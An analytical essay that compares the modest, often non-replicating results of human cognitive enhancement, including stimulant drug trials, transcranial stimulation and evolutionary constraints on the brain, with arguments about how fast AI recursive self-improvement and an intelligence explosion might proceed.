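# What Attempts to Raise Human Intelligence Suggest About the Pace of AI Self-Improvement

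## The comparison between human enhancement and AI self-improvement

Cognitive enhancement is any attempt to raise a healthy person's mental ability above its normal level, rather than to treat an illness or correct a deficiency. People have tried this for decades with drugs, brain training, better schooling and nutrition, and more recently genetic selection. The gains have mostly been small, slow to arrive, or limited to people who had lacked something. Meanwhile, AI companies are using AI systems to do more of the work of building AI systems, and some forecasters expect this to make progress much faster. If people have had so little success at raising their own intelligence, is there reason to expect AI systems to do better at raising theirs?

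### Good's argument

The expectation of runaway improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. The argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
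4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good reasonably guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotes.

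Most of the difficulty is in step 4. A better designer will make a better machine, but the definition doesn't specify how much better or how long the work takes. If each generation's improvement were half the size of the previous one, improvement would never stop, but the total gain would stay below twice the first improvement. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument and addressed this gap by adding a premise, the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

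Recursive self-improvement is the process Good had in mind, in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then helps make a still better one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to develop the idea, reserved the term for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on a task. The process doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. Under the stricter standard in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an AI must design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which no system does yet. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, but people were still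 better at choosing which problems mattered and which results to trust.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that greatly accelerates AI progress. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion if each round adds little or takes too long.

### What an AI could change, and the human counterparts

An AI system could improve itself, or its successor, through its architecture, its weights or its compute. Architecture is the design of the neural network and, in a wider sense, the training method and the code around the network. Weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that hold what it has learned. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. The distinction between weights and architecture matters in practice, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) separates methods that update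 a model's own weights from methods that leave the weights frozen and improve the model's memory, skills or surrounding code.

The ways of raising human intelligence correspond only roughly to improving an AI's architecture, weights or compute. Drugs change how the brain's existing circuits run, and evolution changes the plan of the brain itself, so both belong with architecture. Brain training works through practice, which alters connections between neurons much as training alters an AI's weights. A better environment gives a fixed design more to work with, so it is closest to extra compute. This match is the loosest, because schooling also changes what a brain has learned and could equally be grouped with weights.

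### IQ, g and effect size

An IQ test combines scores on several kinds of task, such as vocabulary, pattern completion and memory for digits. Test makers rescale the total so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115. A single number is useful because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind these correlations. *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (Vinding, 2017) compares such a number to a country's GDP, which predicts a great deal even though countless things go into it.

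Researchers who test an enhancement usually report an effect size, the gap between treated and untreated people in standard deviations:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) / standard deviation

On an IQ test, an effect size of 0.2 is 3 points (0.2 × 15) and would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An effect size of 1 is 15 points and would move them to the 84th. This conversion holds only when the outcome is a full IQ test, so an effect of 0.2 on one memory task does not amount to a gain of 3 IQ points.

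A higher score also does not always mean higher ability. Someone who has seen the answers scores better without thinking any better, and weeks of practice on one type of puzzle can have a similar effect. To show that ability rose, researchers need gains on tasks that people did not practise, preferably of several different kinds. AI benchmarks have the same weakness. The AI researcher François Chollet explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he built the ARC benchmark as a kind of IQ test for machines that would resist memorisation. In a comment reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that passing the first version proves some ability to handle unfamiliar problems but "says rather little" about how intelligent a system is.

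Studies of human enhancement and AI progress also use different units. IQ places people relative to other people and has no true zero, so "twice as intelligent" means nothing on that scale. AI researchers measure quantities that can double, such as the compute that a better method saves. No formula converts a gain of 3 IQ points into a rate of AI progress, but an explanation of why one way of raising human intelligence stalled can carry over to AI.

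### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet used the human record to argue against Good. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded under an earlier name.

Chollet argued that no human mind has designed an intelligence greater than its own. If superhuman AI arrives, he expects civilisation as a whole to have produced it, using books, computers and mathematics, and he thinks an AI will be no more able than a person to do the same alone. He reasoned that a brain works only as part of a larger system. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, he argued, and a gifted person 10,000 years ago, with no writing and few cognitive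 challenges, had little to use the gift on. Even today, people with very high IQs do not gain proportionally exceptional control over their circumstances. On this view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. Chollet added that self-improving loops already exist in science and the economy, and that bottlenecks hold them to roughly linear progress.

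He also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world presents only a small, orderly subset of those problems, on which some methods are plainly more general than others. For example, a program that always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads predicts well only for coins with about that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), soon does nearly as well with those coins and also works for coins with other biases. A person is more general still, because they can spot repeating patterns that Laplace's rule misses, and the theorem does not rule out intelligence more general than a person's.

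Yudkowsky granted that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings but denied that it must need a lot. Human Go players learn from a vast store of recorded games and from stronger opponents. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed them all after three days of playing against itself. Children raised without company are weak evidence about what an engineer could build, because our ancestors always had company, so evolution didn't select for brains that could develop alone.

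Yudkowsky argues that even gifted people, such as the mathematician John von Neumann, have much the same brain design as everyone else. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. On this argument, the range of human ability is a poor guide to the range of possible ability, just as the failure of even the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets would not have shown that humans couldn't build them.

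Yudkowsky gave two counterexamples to the claim about civilisation. Human civilisation put great effort into chess and Go, and single machines overtook it in both. Garry Kasparov also won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters, which suggests that human minds combine inefficiently. Against the claim that progress is linear, Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of world GDP, though he broadly agreed that recent science looks linear and blamed human institutions. He thought that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, limits on computing might cut the speed-up to fiftyfold, which would still be a very large change. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains one person's influence, but disagreed with him about linear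 progress, arguing that science accelerates because its results become tools for more science.

Yudkowsky is more convincing than Chollet on human variation, but his evidence from Go is weaker than he suggests because Go gives unusually clear feedback. The program has the exact rules and learns who won at the end of each game, whereas a new AI design may need a long and expensive training run before anyone can judge it. Chollet's central observation, that no single mind has designed a better one, hardly matters once the self-improving system is a whole laboratory, including its people. He was right that civilisation did the designing, but it is still unclear how fast that work will go as AI supplies more of the labour.

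Such a feedback loop can still be slow. In the book excerpt *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam at length. Naam's example is the chipmaker Intel, which for decades used faster chips to help design the next ones, yet grew more slowly as it got larger. Yudkowsky responded to such examples by saying that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, and that the neutrons in a nuclear weapon form one too. That is true, but it doesn't settle which kind of loop AI research resembles.

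### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but questions whether their intelligence would then grow as explosively as the hypothesis requires. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Many advocates therefore assume faster, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

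Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI self-improvement would sustain rapid growth. First, extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a burst of fast growth is not evidence of sustained growth. Second, ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on them. Third, bottlenecks limit the overall speed of a process. If nine-tenths of it becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole runs only ten times faster. Fourth, physical limits are getting close, as transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fifth, performance grows more slowly than its inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains.

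The last of these is the weakest, because whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The fishing argument is much stronger. Thorstad says explicitly that it concerns the problems and not the minds that work on them, so replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining problems easier. It could greatly increase research effort, though, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as depending on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, which is hard to predict early on.

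Thorstad also attacks the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it with the example of Alan Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from a single moment at the start of the field, and that it confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but could not have done what he did. The same objection applies to human enhancement, because a few extra IQ points need not make anyone proportionately better at research.

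Defenders of the hypothesis have partly changed their position. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the objections to the weak version are less compelling and that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

### When a human failure is evidence about AI

A past failure to enhance humans is evidence about AI only if its cause also applies to AI. If an attempt to improve memory fails because the brain corrects any disturbance to its chemistry, the failure tells us little about AI, since a neural network running on chips has no such chemistry. But if it fails because any system that remembers more also has more irrelevant material to search through, an AI could face the same problem. Often nobody knows which explanation is right, so the failure should count as partial evidence. Someone who gives the general explanation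 a 30% chance of being right should see a 30% chance that AI will face the same obstacle for that reason.

AI avoids several of the obstacles to human enhancement, but it may have obstacles of its own. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's full code is known, that it can run on faster hardware, and that operators can copy it together with everything it has learned. None of this is true of a person. Chalmers's version of Good's argument needs what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* gives programming as a candidate because all known software seems improvable. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show how large the improvements will be.

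Five causes could explain most of the disappointing human record. Evolution may have already tuned the brain, so that most changes make it worse. Gains from practice may not carry over to other tasks. Inputs such as food and schooling may saturate, helping people who lack them a great deal and everyone else little. Each round of improvement may be slow, since a human generation takes decades. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the length of one round as central to AI as well, with the fastest growth likely to end once developers can shorten the round no further. Feedback may also be weak, because a slightly cleverer person is not much better at making people cleverer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the equivalent quantity in AI as the gain in research productivity that remains after the whole development process, including human review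 and limited room for experiments.

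## Drugs and brain stimulation in healthy adults

Drugs and electrical stimulation are the most direct ways to try to improve an adult brain, and their effects usually last a few hours. Many people think the drugs work. *Beyond attention* cites a global survey in which 14% of respondents had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their mental performance, up from 5% in 2015.

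### What the drugs do

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. All three drugs act on dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that brain cells use to signal. Dopamine is heavily involved in motivation and the expectation of reward, and noradrenaline in alertness. A cell releases them into the narrow gap between itself and the next cell, and proteins called transporters then pump them back.

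*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) describes how each drug interferes with this cycle. Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the noradrenaline transporter, so both chemicals stay in the gap for longer. Dextroamphetamine, or d-amphetamine, does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil's mechanism is less clear. It slows the removal of dopamine, affects the removal of noradrenaline, and changes the levels of two other signalling chemicals, glutamate and GABA.

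The drugs strengthen signals that the brain already sends, in many regions at once. Like brain stimulation, they don't give the brain new circuits or knowledge. They may therefore change how hard people work more than how well they reason.

### How large the gains are

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The overall effect size was 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, and d-amphetamine had no effect. Methylphenidate helped with recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response (0.27). Modafinil helped with memory updating, or replacing old items in mind with new ones (0.28).

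Effects of 0.12 and 0.21 would equal 1.8 and about 3 points on a full IQ test. This conversion overstates the drugs' benefit, because the studies used narrow tasks such as remembering a list or watching for a signal. The researchers also tested participants while a single dose was active, whereas a 3-point IQ difference between two people normally lasts for years.

The estimate for modafinil has held up fairly well. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combined 19 placebo-controlled trials and found an effect of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15). Doses of 200 mg did not work significantly better than 100 mg. The effect also did not differ significantly between attention, memory, executive function and processing speed, which makes the specific gain in memory updating look less certain.

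### The knapsack trial

Most laboratory tasks are much simpler than the problems people face at work, so Bowman and colleagues chose a hard one. In the knapsack problem, a person is given items, each with a weight and a value, and looks for the most valuable combination within a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations (2^12), and every further item doubles that number. The obvious "greedy" method, adding items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing more fits, solves the easiest problems. In the hardest problems in the trial, a person had to choose as many as four particular items before the greedy method would lead to the best combination.

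Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 made four laboratory visits, at least a week apart. Each took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one per visit, in an order that varied between people. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was being taken. Ninety minutes after each dose, the volunteers worked on eight problems, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The software added up the weights and values, so the task depended more on how people searched than on mental arithmetic.

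The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and made six more moves, each adding or removing one item. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems with the drug as on the hardest ones with a placebo. Dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and seven moves. Modafinil's increases were smaller and not statistically significant.

This effort did not lead to better answers. Participants found the best combination about half the time, which the drugs did not significantly change, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. The value they gained per move fell on all three drugs, on average by as much as if the problems had become 1.5 steps harder on a scale from 0 to 4. The reason may be that people were trying more combinations with less of a plan. On the drugs, their first full knapsack had fewer items in common with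 the best solution and looked more random.

The drugs also affected strong and weak performers differently. People whose moves gained more value than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. The correlation between people's results on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Chance variation between visits would weaken a positive correlation but would not normally make it negative.

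Even so, the reversal needs replication before anyone relies on it. Forty people is a small sample for comparing individuals, and the researchers set no hypotheses in advance. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is odd because the two drugs work in much the same way. The trial is good evidence that extra effort failed to produce better solutions, but weaker evidence that the drugs do harm.

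### Memory, exams and harder tests

*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 48 men took a placebo on one day and either methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. The men who took methylphenidate remembered about 21 of 72 words a day after learning them, compared with 14 after the placebo, but their recall of a second list, which they heard instead of reading, did not reliably improve. Caffeine shortened reaction times from 403 to 390 milliseconds. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test, and none of the three substances significantly improved logical reasoning or working memory. With only 16 men per substance, though, the trial could easily have missed small effects.

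Better recall should help students in exams, and Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) ran the first experiment on this in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*. Seventy-five students read four short texts on topics such as Norse settlements and sat an exam on them the next day. Those who took only placebos scored 37.8 out of 72 on average. Those who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying scored 39.4, and those who took it before the exam scored 40.9. The differences were not statistically significant and the results make a dramatic improvement unlikely, but the paper's title is too strong because a modest improvement remains possible. The 3.1-point lead over placebo is about a third of a standard deviation, which is more than the average effect Roberts and colleagues found, and a trial with about 25 students per group will usually miss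 an effect of that size.

Some researchers think the usual tests hide the benefits of modafinil. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, reviewed studies from 1990 to 2014 and objected that many used tests meant for ill people. A healthy student may score close to the maximum on such a test without the drug, which leaves little room for improvement (a ceiling effect). On basic tests, most studies found better executive function (the planning and control of one's own thinking), but only half found gains in attention or in learning and memory, and a few found worse creative thinking. On more complex tests, modafinil improved attention, executive function and learning fairly consistently.

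The point about ceilings is reasonable, but it cannot explain the knapsack result. People solved only half of those problems, so they had plenty of room to improve, yet modafinil did not help. The number of studies that report a benefit is also a poor guide to its size. Battleday and Brem may be right about some complex tasks, and it would help to know which ones.

Repantis and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which players who took methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine thought for longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time. The drugs appeared to help once the researchers set the time limits aside, which suggests that thinking for longer improved play but took more time than the players had.

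### Why more stimulation can make performance worse

Many researchers describe the relation between stimulation and performance as an inverted U, with performance rising up to a point and then falling. A drug would then help people who start below the peak, but would either do nothing for people already at the peak or make them worse. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments that fit this pattern. Weak performers improved the most, while strong performers stayed the same or got worse, often while believing they had improved.

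One study compared brain scans from 5,795 children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning, and then checked the findings in five adults. Children who had taken a stimulant had different connections in brain networks for arousal and reward, but not in the networks that direct attention. The pattern resembled that of children who slept longer. Children with ADHD did better at school and on cognitive tests if they took a stimulant, and children who slept too little got better grades if they took one. Well-rested children without ADHD who took a stimulant reacted faster but did no better otherwise. The study did not assign stimulants at random, so other differences between the children could explain part of these results.

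A small trial in student pilots also suggests that stimulants mostly make up for missing sleep. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, eleven pilots stayed awake for 24 hours, and modafinil improved their vigilance at 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. But the benefit may not be limited to tired people. Lyu, Corriveau and colleagues (2025) found in *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* that a single 20 mg dose improved sustained attention in healthy adults and changed attention networks as well as arousal networks. The evidence for the inverted U is also mixed. Two small trials, one by Repantis and colleagues and one by Sambeth and colleagues, found no link between people's starting ability and their response to the drug.

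A simple model of attention shows how an inverted U can arise even when nothing has gone wrong in the brain. Suppose that a person works on one idea for t seconds before dropping it, and that switching to another idea takes T seconds. If F(t) is the progress they make on the first idea, their average progress per second is

rate = F(t) / (t + T)

Most of the progress on an idea tends to come early. To represent this, let F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly and then levels off at 1, and let T be 5 seconds.

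| Seconds on one idea (t) | Progress on it, F(t) | Average progress per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.067 |

The best time to switch is when progress on the current idea has slowed to the average rate, because after that point staying yields less than moving on. Here that happens after about 2.9 seconds. Suppose a drug makes people persist two seconds longer. A distractible person who would have switched after one second sees their average rate of progress rise from 0.075 to 0.104, a gain of 39%. A more focused person who would have switched after three seconds sees it drop from 0.104 to 0.095, a loss of 9%.

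The numbers are only illustrative, and stimulants do more than lengthen attention. The model fits the chess players, who benefited from thinking longer until they ran out of time, but it does not explain why people's moves in the knapsack trial became more random. It also covers only losses within a single task, whereas a drug may improve one ability at the expense of another.

AI agents face this trade-off too, because it does not depend on dopamine. An agent looking for a proof or a software bug has to decide when to give up on an approach, and making it more persistent will help only up to a point. But its developers, unlike a person taking a pill, can choose a different setting for each kind of task, test it on thousands of runs and keep it permanently.

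They can also change the other terms in the formula. If switching took 2.5 seconds instead of 5, the best possible rate would rise from 0.104 to 0.156, which is higher than adjusting persistence alone could achieve. Stimulants seem mainly to move people along a curve, while a better architecture or faster hardware could raise the whole curve. The drug trials are a reason to expect little from adjusting a setting that is already close to its best value, but much weaker evidence about the effects of redesigning the system.

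### Electrical brain stimulation

Electrical stimulation should in principle be more precise than a drug, because researchers can aim it at one region. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a device passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, typically at 0.5 to 2 milliamperes for 5 to 30 minutes. The current is too weak to make neurons fire by itself, but it shifts their voltage, making them either more likely or less likely to fire. Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) uses a current that reverses direction many times a second, usually to strengthen a brain rhythm of the same frequency.

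The average effects of brain stimulation are about as small as those of the drugs. *Transcranial electrical stimulation for memory enhancement* pooled 119 trials with 3,786 healthy adults and found an effect of 0.19 on memory, which shrank after a day or longer. *Effects of publicly available non-invasive brain stimulation on attentional functions* found an effect of 0.24 on attention across 58 trials. Both analyses reported publication bias, which arises when researchers publish successful experiments more often than failed ones, so the true effects are probably smaller.

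Publication bias can account for most of an apparent benefit. Hou, Mao and Zhang (2025), in *Effect of theta-transcranial alternating current stimulation on working memory performance*, combined 21 studies of tACS at 4 to 8 cycles per second, a rhythm that the brain produces during working memory tasks. The average effect was 0.41, about twice that of methylphenidate. They then applied a standard correction, which estimates how many unfavourable results are missing from the literature and fills them in. The effect fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Hou and colleagues still conclude that the method enhances working memory, but their corrected figure doesn't support this. The correction is rough and can remove too much, so the true effect may lie between the two figures. More studies that register their hypotheses and methods beforehand would help to settle the question.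 Scientific American reported that 98 of the 102 studies in another analysis of tACS had not done so.

Attempts to confirm promising results have often failed. An earlier experiment had found that tDCS over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, let people hold more in visual working memory. Jiang, Jones and von Bastian tested the same idea with a pre-registered plan and found no improvement (*TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity*). Two 2025 papers also reported null results where previous studies had sometimes found a benefit. Arar, Hirsch and colleagues tested memory retrieval (*Prefrontal tDCS fails to modulate memory retrieval in younger and older adults*), and Tobback, Saeys and colleagues tested inhibitory control with a large sample and several electrode arrangements (*Transcranial electric stimulation fails to enhance inhibitory control*).

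Stimulation might still make practice more effective. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 23 studies in which everyone did the same training but only some received real stimulation. The stimulated groups did better by 0.19 overall. Their advantage was 0.42 on the tasks they had practised and 0.13, which was not statistically significant, on other working memory tasks. The difference between those two figures was not significant either, so it is too early to say that stimulation helps only with practised tasks. The quality of the evidence is a bigger concern, since Wang and colleagues rated only one of 40 sets of results as at low risk of bias.

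One problem is that researchers do not know how to set the current. Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, examined 721 effects from 106 reports to test whether ten design choices mattered, including the target region and the current's strength and duration. Most made no consistent difference. The paper also cites evidence that 1 milliampere can make motor neurons less excitable while 2 milliamperes make them more excitable, and that the effect of a steady current can reverse after 13 minutes. Heads and brains also differ in shape, so the same electrodes deliver different currents to different people.

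AI developers have much better control over what they change, because they can alter one thing in a copy of a network and give both versions the same questions. This makes small gains more valuable, since developers can keep a confirmed improvement and build on it, while the effects of stimulation mostly fade. They can still fool themselves, as tACS researchers seem to have done. A team that tries a hundred changes and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score has selected partly for luck, and has to retest that change on new questions to learn how much of the gain is real.

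## Why an evolved brain is hard to improve

Natural selection may explain why drugs and weak electric currents do so little for healthy adults. Over millions of years, variations in the brain that helped people leave more descendants tended to spread. If a small change in brain chemistry made people much cleverer without drawbacks, a mutation with the same effect would probably have spread long ago.

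In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge, which asks why, if a proposed change would be an enhancement, we have not already evolved to be that way. If nobody can answer, the change may well have a hidden drawback. A good answer removes that doubt, though the change may still fail for other reasons.

### Three ways to answer the challenge

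Conditions may have changed since our ancestors lived by hunting and gathering. Someone absorbed in a single task could have missed a predator, so some distractibility was useful. Modern work often rewards hours of concentration on text or numbers, so a drug that shifts attention towards one task might help today. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives methylphenidate as an example. But this argument doesn't guarantee that a drug will improve results, since people who took methylphenidate in the knapsack trial worked harder without finding better solutions. The argument is also weaker for drugs that keep people awake, such as modafinil, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

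People may also value an ability for more than its effect on reproduction. If a change improved mathematical ability but made people less interested in having children, natural selection would have removed it, yet some people would gladly accept it. Bostrom and Sandberg require anyone who makes this argument to identify the drawback, because an unknown drawback could be a serious illness. For example, researchers engineered "Doogie" mice to have better memories, but the mice were also more sensitive to pain.

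Finally, engineers have materials and methods that evolution lacked. No animal could have evolved a high-performance silicon chip, so the fact that our brains don't contain chips does not show that chips would be useless there. This argument works only if evolution could not have produced the same effect another way, so it probably does not apply to methylphenidate. No human body makes the drug, but it works mainly by blocking dopamine transporters, and a mutation that led cells to make fewer transporters might have had a similar effect.

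Evolution can also be slow to spread a change that is within its reach. Suppose that a gene variant starts as one copy in 10,000 and that each copy raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s. It will make up half of all copies after about

generations = ln(9,999) / s ≈ 9.2 / s

A variant with an advantage of 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, while one with an advantage of 10% takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years. A slightly useful variant could therefore still be rare today, but one that greatly improved survival should have spread unless it arose very recently.

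The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object that the challenge relies on an exaggerated view of evolution's skill as a designer. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the exaggeration only makes the test stricter, so a proposal that passes looks more promising. This is a fair defence of the proposals that pass, but a stricter test will also reject some changes that would have worked.

### Energy, birth and wiring

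The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the share is about 8% in other primates and 3–4% in most mammals. Estimates for human newborns range from 60% to 87%. An ancestor whose brain used more energy needed more food, even when food was scarce, whether or not the extra thinking helped to find it.

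In *A model for brain life history evolution*, selection favours a larger brain, despite the energy it uses, when food is difficult to get and a little more skill brings in much more of it. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that cooking let our ancestors get past an energy limit that other apes could not. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may have to forage for eight hours a day. Humans have 86 billion, and cooked food provides enough calories to sustain them.

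Food is no longer scarce for most people in rich countries. An adult who burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest uses about 320 of them on the brain, so doubling the brain's consumption would take about one extra sandwich a day. The energy limit is therefore one of the best reasons to think evolution left room for improvement. But eating more does not make a healthy brain do more, and nobody yet has a safe way to turn the extra calories into better thinking.

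Birth sets another limit, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A wider pelvis would make birth safer but walking less efficient. The brain could instead grow more after birth, but that would have left our ancestors' children helpless for longer, which was dangerous. Caesarean sections and safer childhoods have relaxed both constraints.

A bigger brain, however, would probably bring only a modest gain. Bostrom and his co-authors put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at 0.33 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2021. A brain one standard deviation larger than average therefore corresponds to an IQ 5 to 6 points higher on average, and brain size may not cause the whole difference.

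In a larger brain, signals also have to travel further along axons, the thin fibres that connect neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of width. To double the speed, an axon would have to be four times as wide, using four times the energy and taking up sixteen times the volume.

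Making neurons smaller would shorten the distances between them, but very thin axons are unreliable. A neuron produces its signals by opening and closing protein gates called ion channels, which heat can also open or close at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening by accident has little effect. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred.

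These limits are more severe for some brain designs than for others. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more neurons, because its neurons are larger. In primates, most neurons stay small as brain size increases across species, so a brain twice as large has roughly twice as many. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with our 1.4. Primates gained this advantage from a different way of building the brain, which no drug given to a rodent could have produced.

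Some neuroscientists suspect that the brain's basic design has little room left for improvement, because bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have similar circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. This is some evidence that evolution can't reach a better arrangement of neurons, but it doesn't rule out a better design made from other materials.

### When improving one ability costs another

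Many of these constraints make abilities compete for the same energy, space or attention. *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* reports that people's mental and physical performance compete for energy, with brain function relatively protected. Two mental abilities could also compete, which would be a separate problem from the inverted U within a single task.

If two abilities share a fixed resource and both have diminishing returns, a brain that already divides the resource well will lose more than it gains from changing the split. This would happen, for example, if performance on each ability equaled the square root of its share.

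| Share for A | Performance on A | Performance on B | Total | Total if A counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.38 | 2.22 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 2.21 |

When the two abilities matter equally, an even split is best. Giving A 70% instead raises A by 0.13 but lowers B by 0.16, and giving it 90% raises A by 0.24 but lowers B by 0.39. But someone who starts with only 20% for A benefits from a shift towards the middle. An enhancer may therefore help people whose abilities are out of balance while making others worse overall.

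The last column shows what happens when conditions change. If modern life makes A twice as valuable, the best share for A rises from 50% to 80%, and a person who moves to that share gains about 5%. Doubling the shared resource would improve both abilities by 41%. These numbers depend on the curves I assumed for illustration, but in general a brain that was well balanced for the old conditions has less to gain from moving resources around than from getting many more of them.

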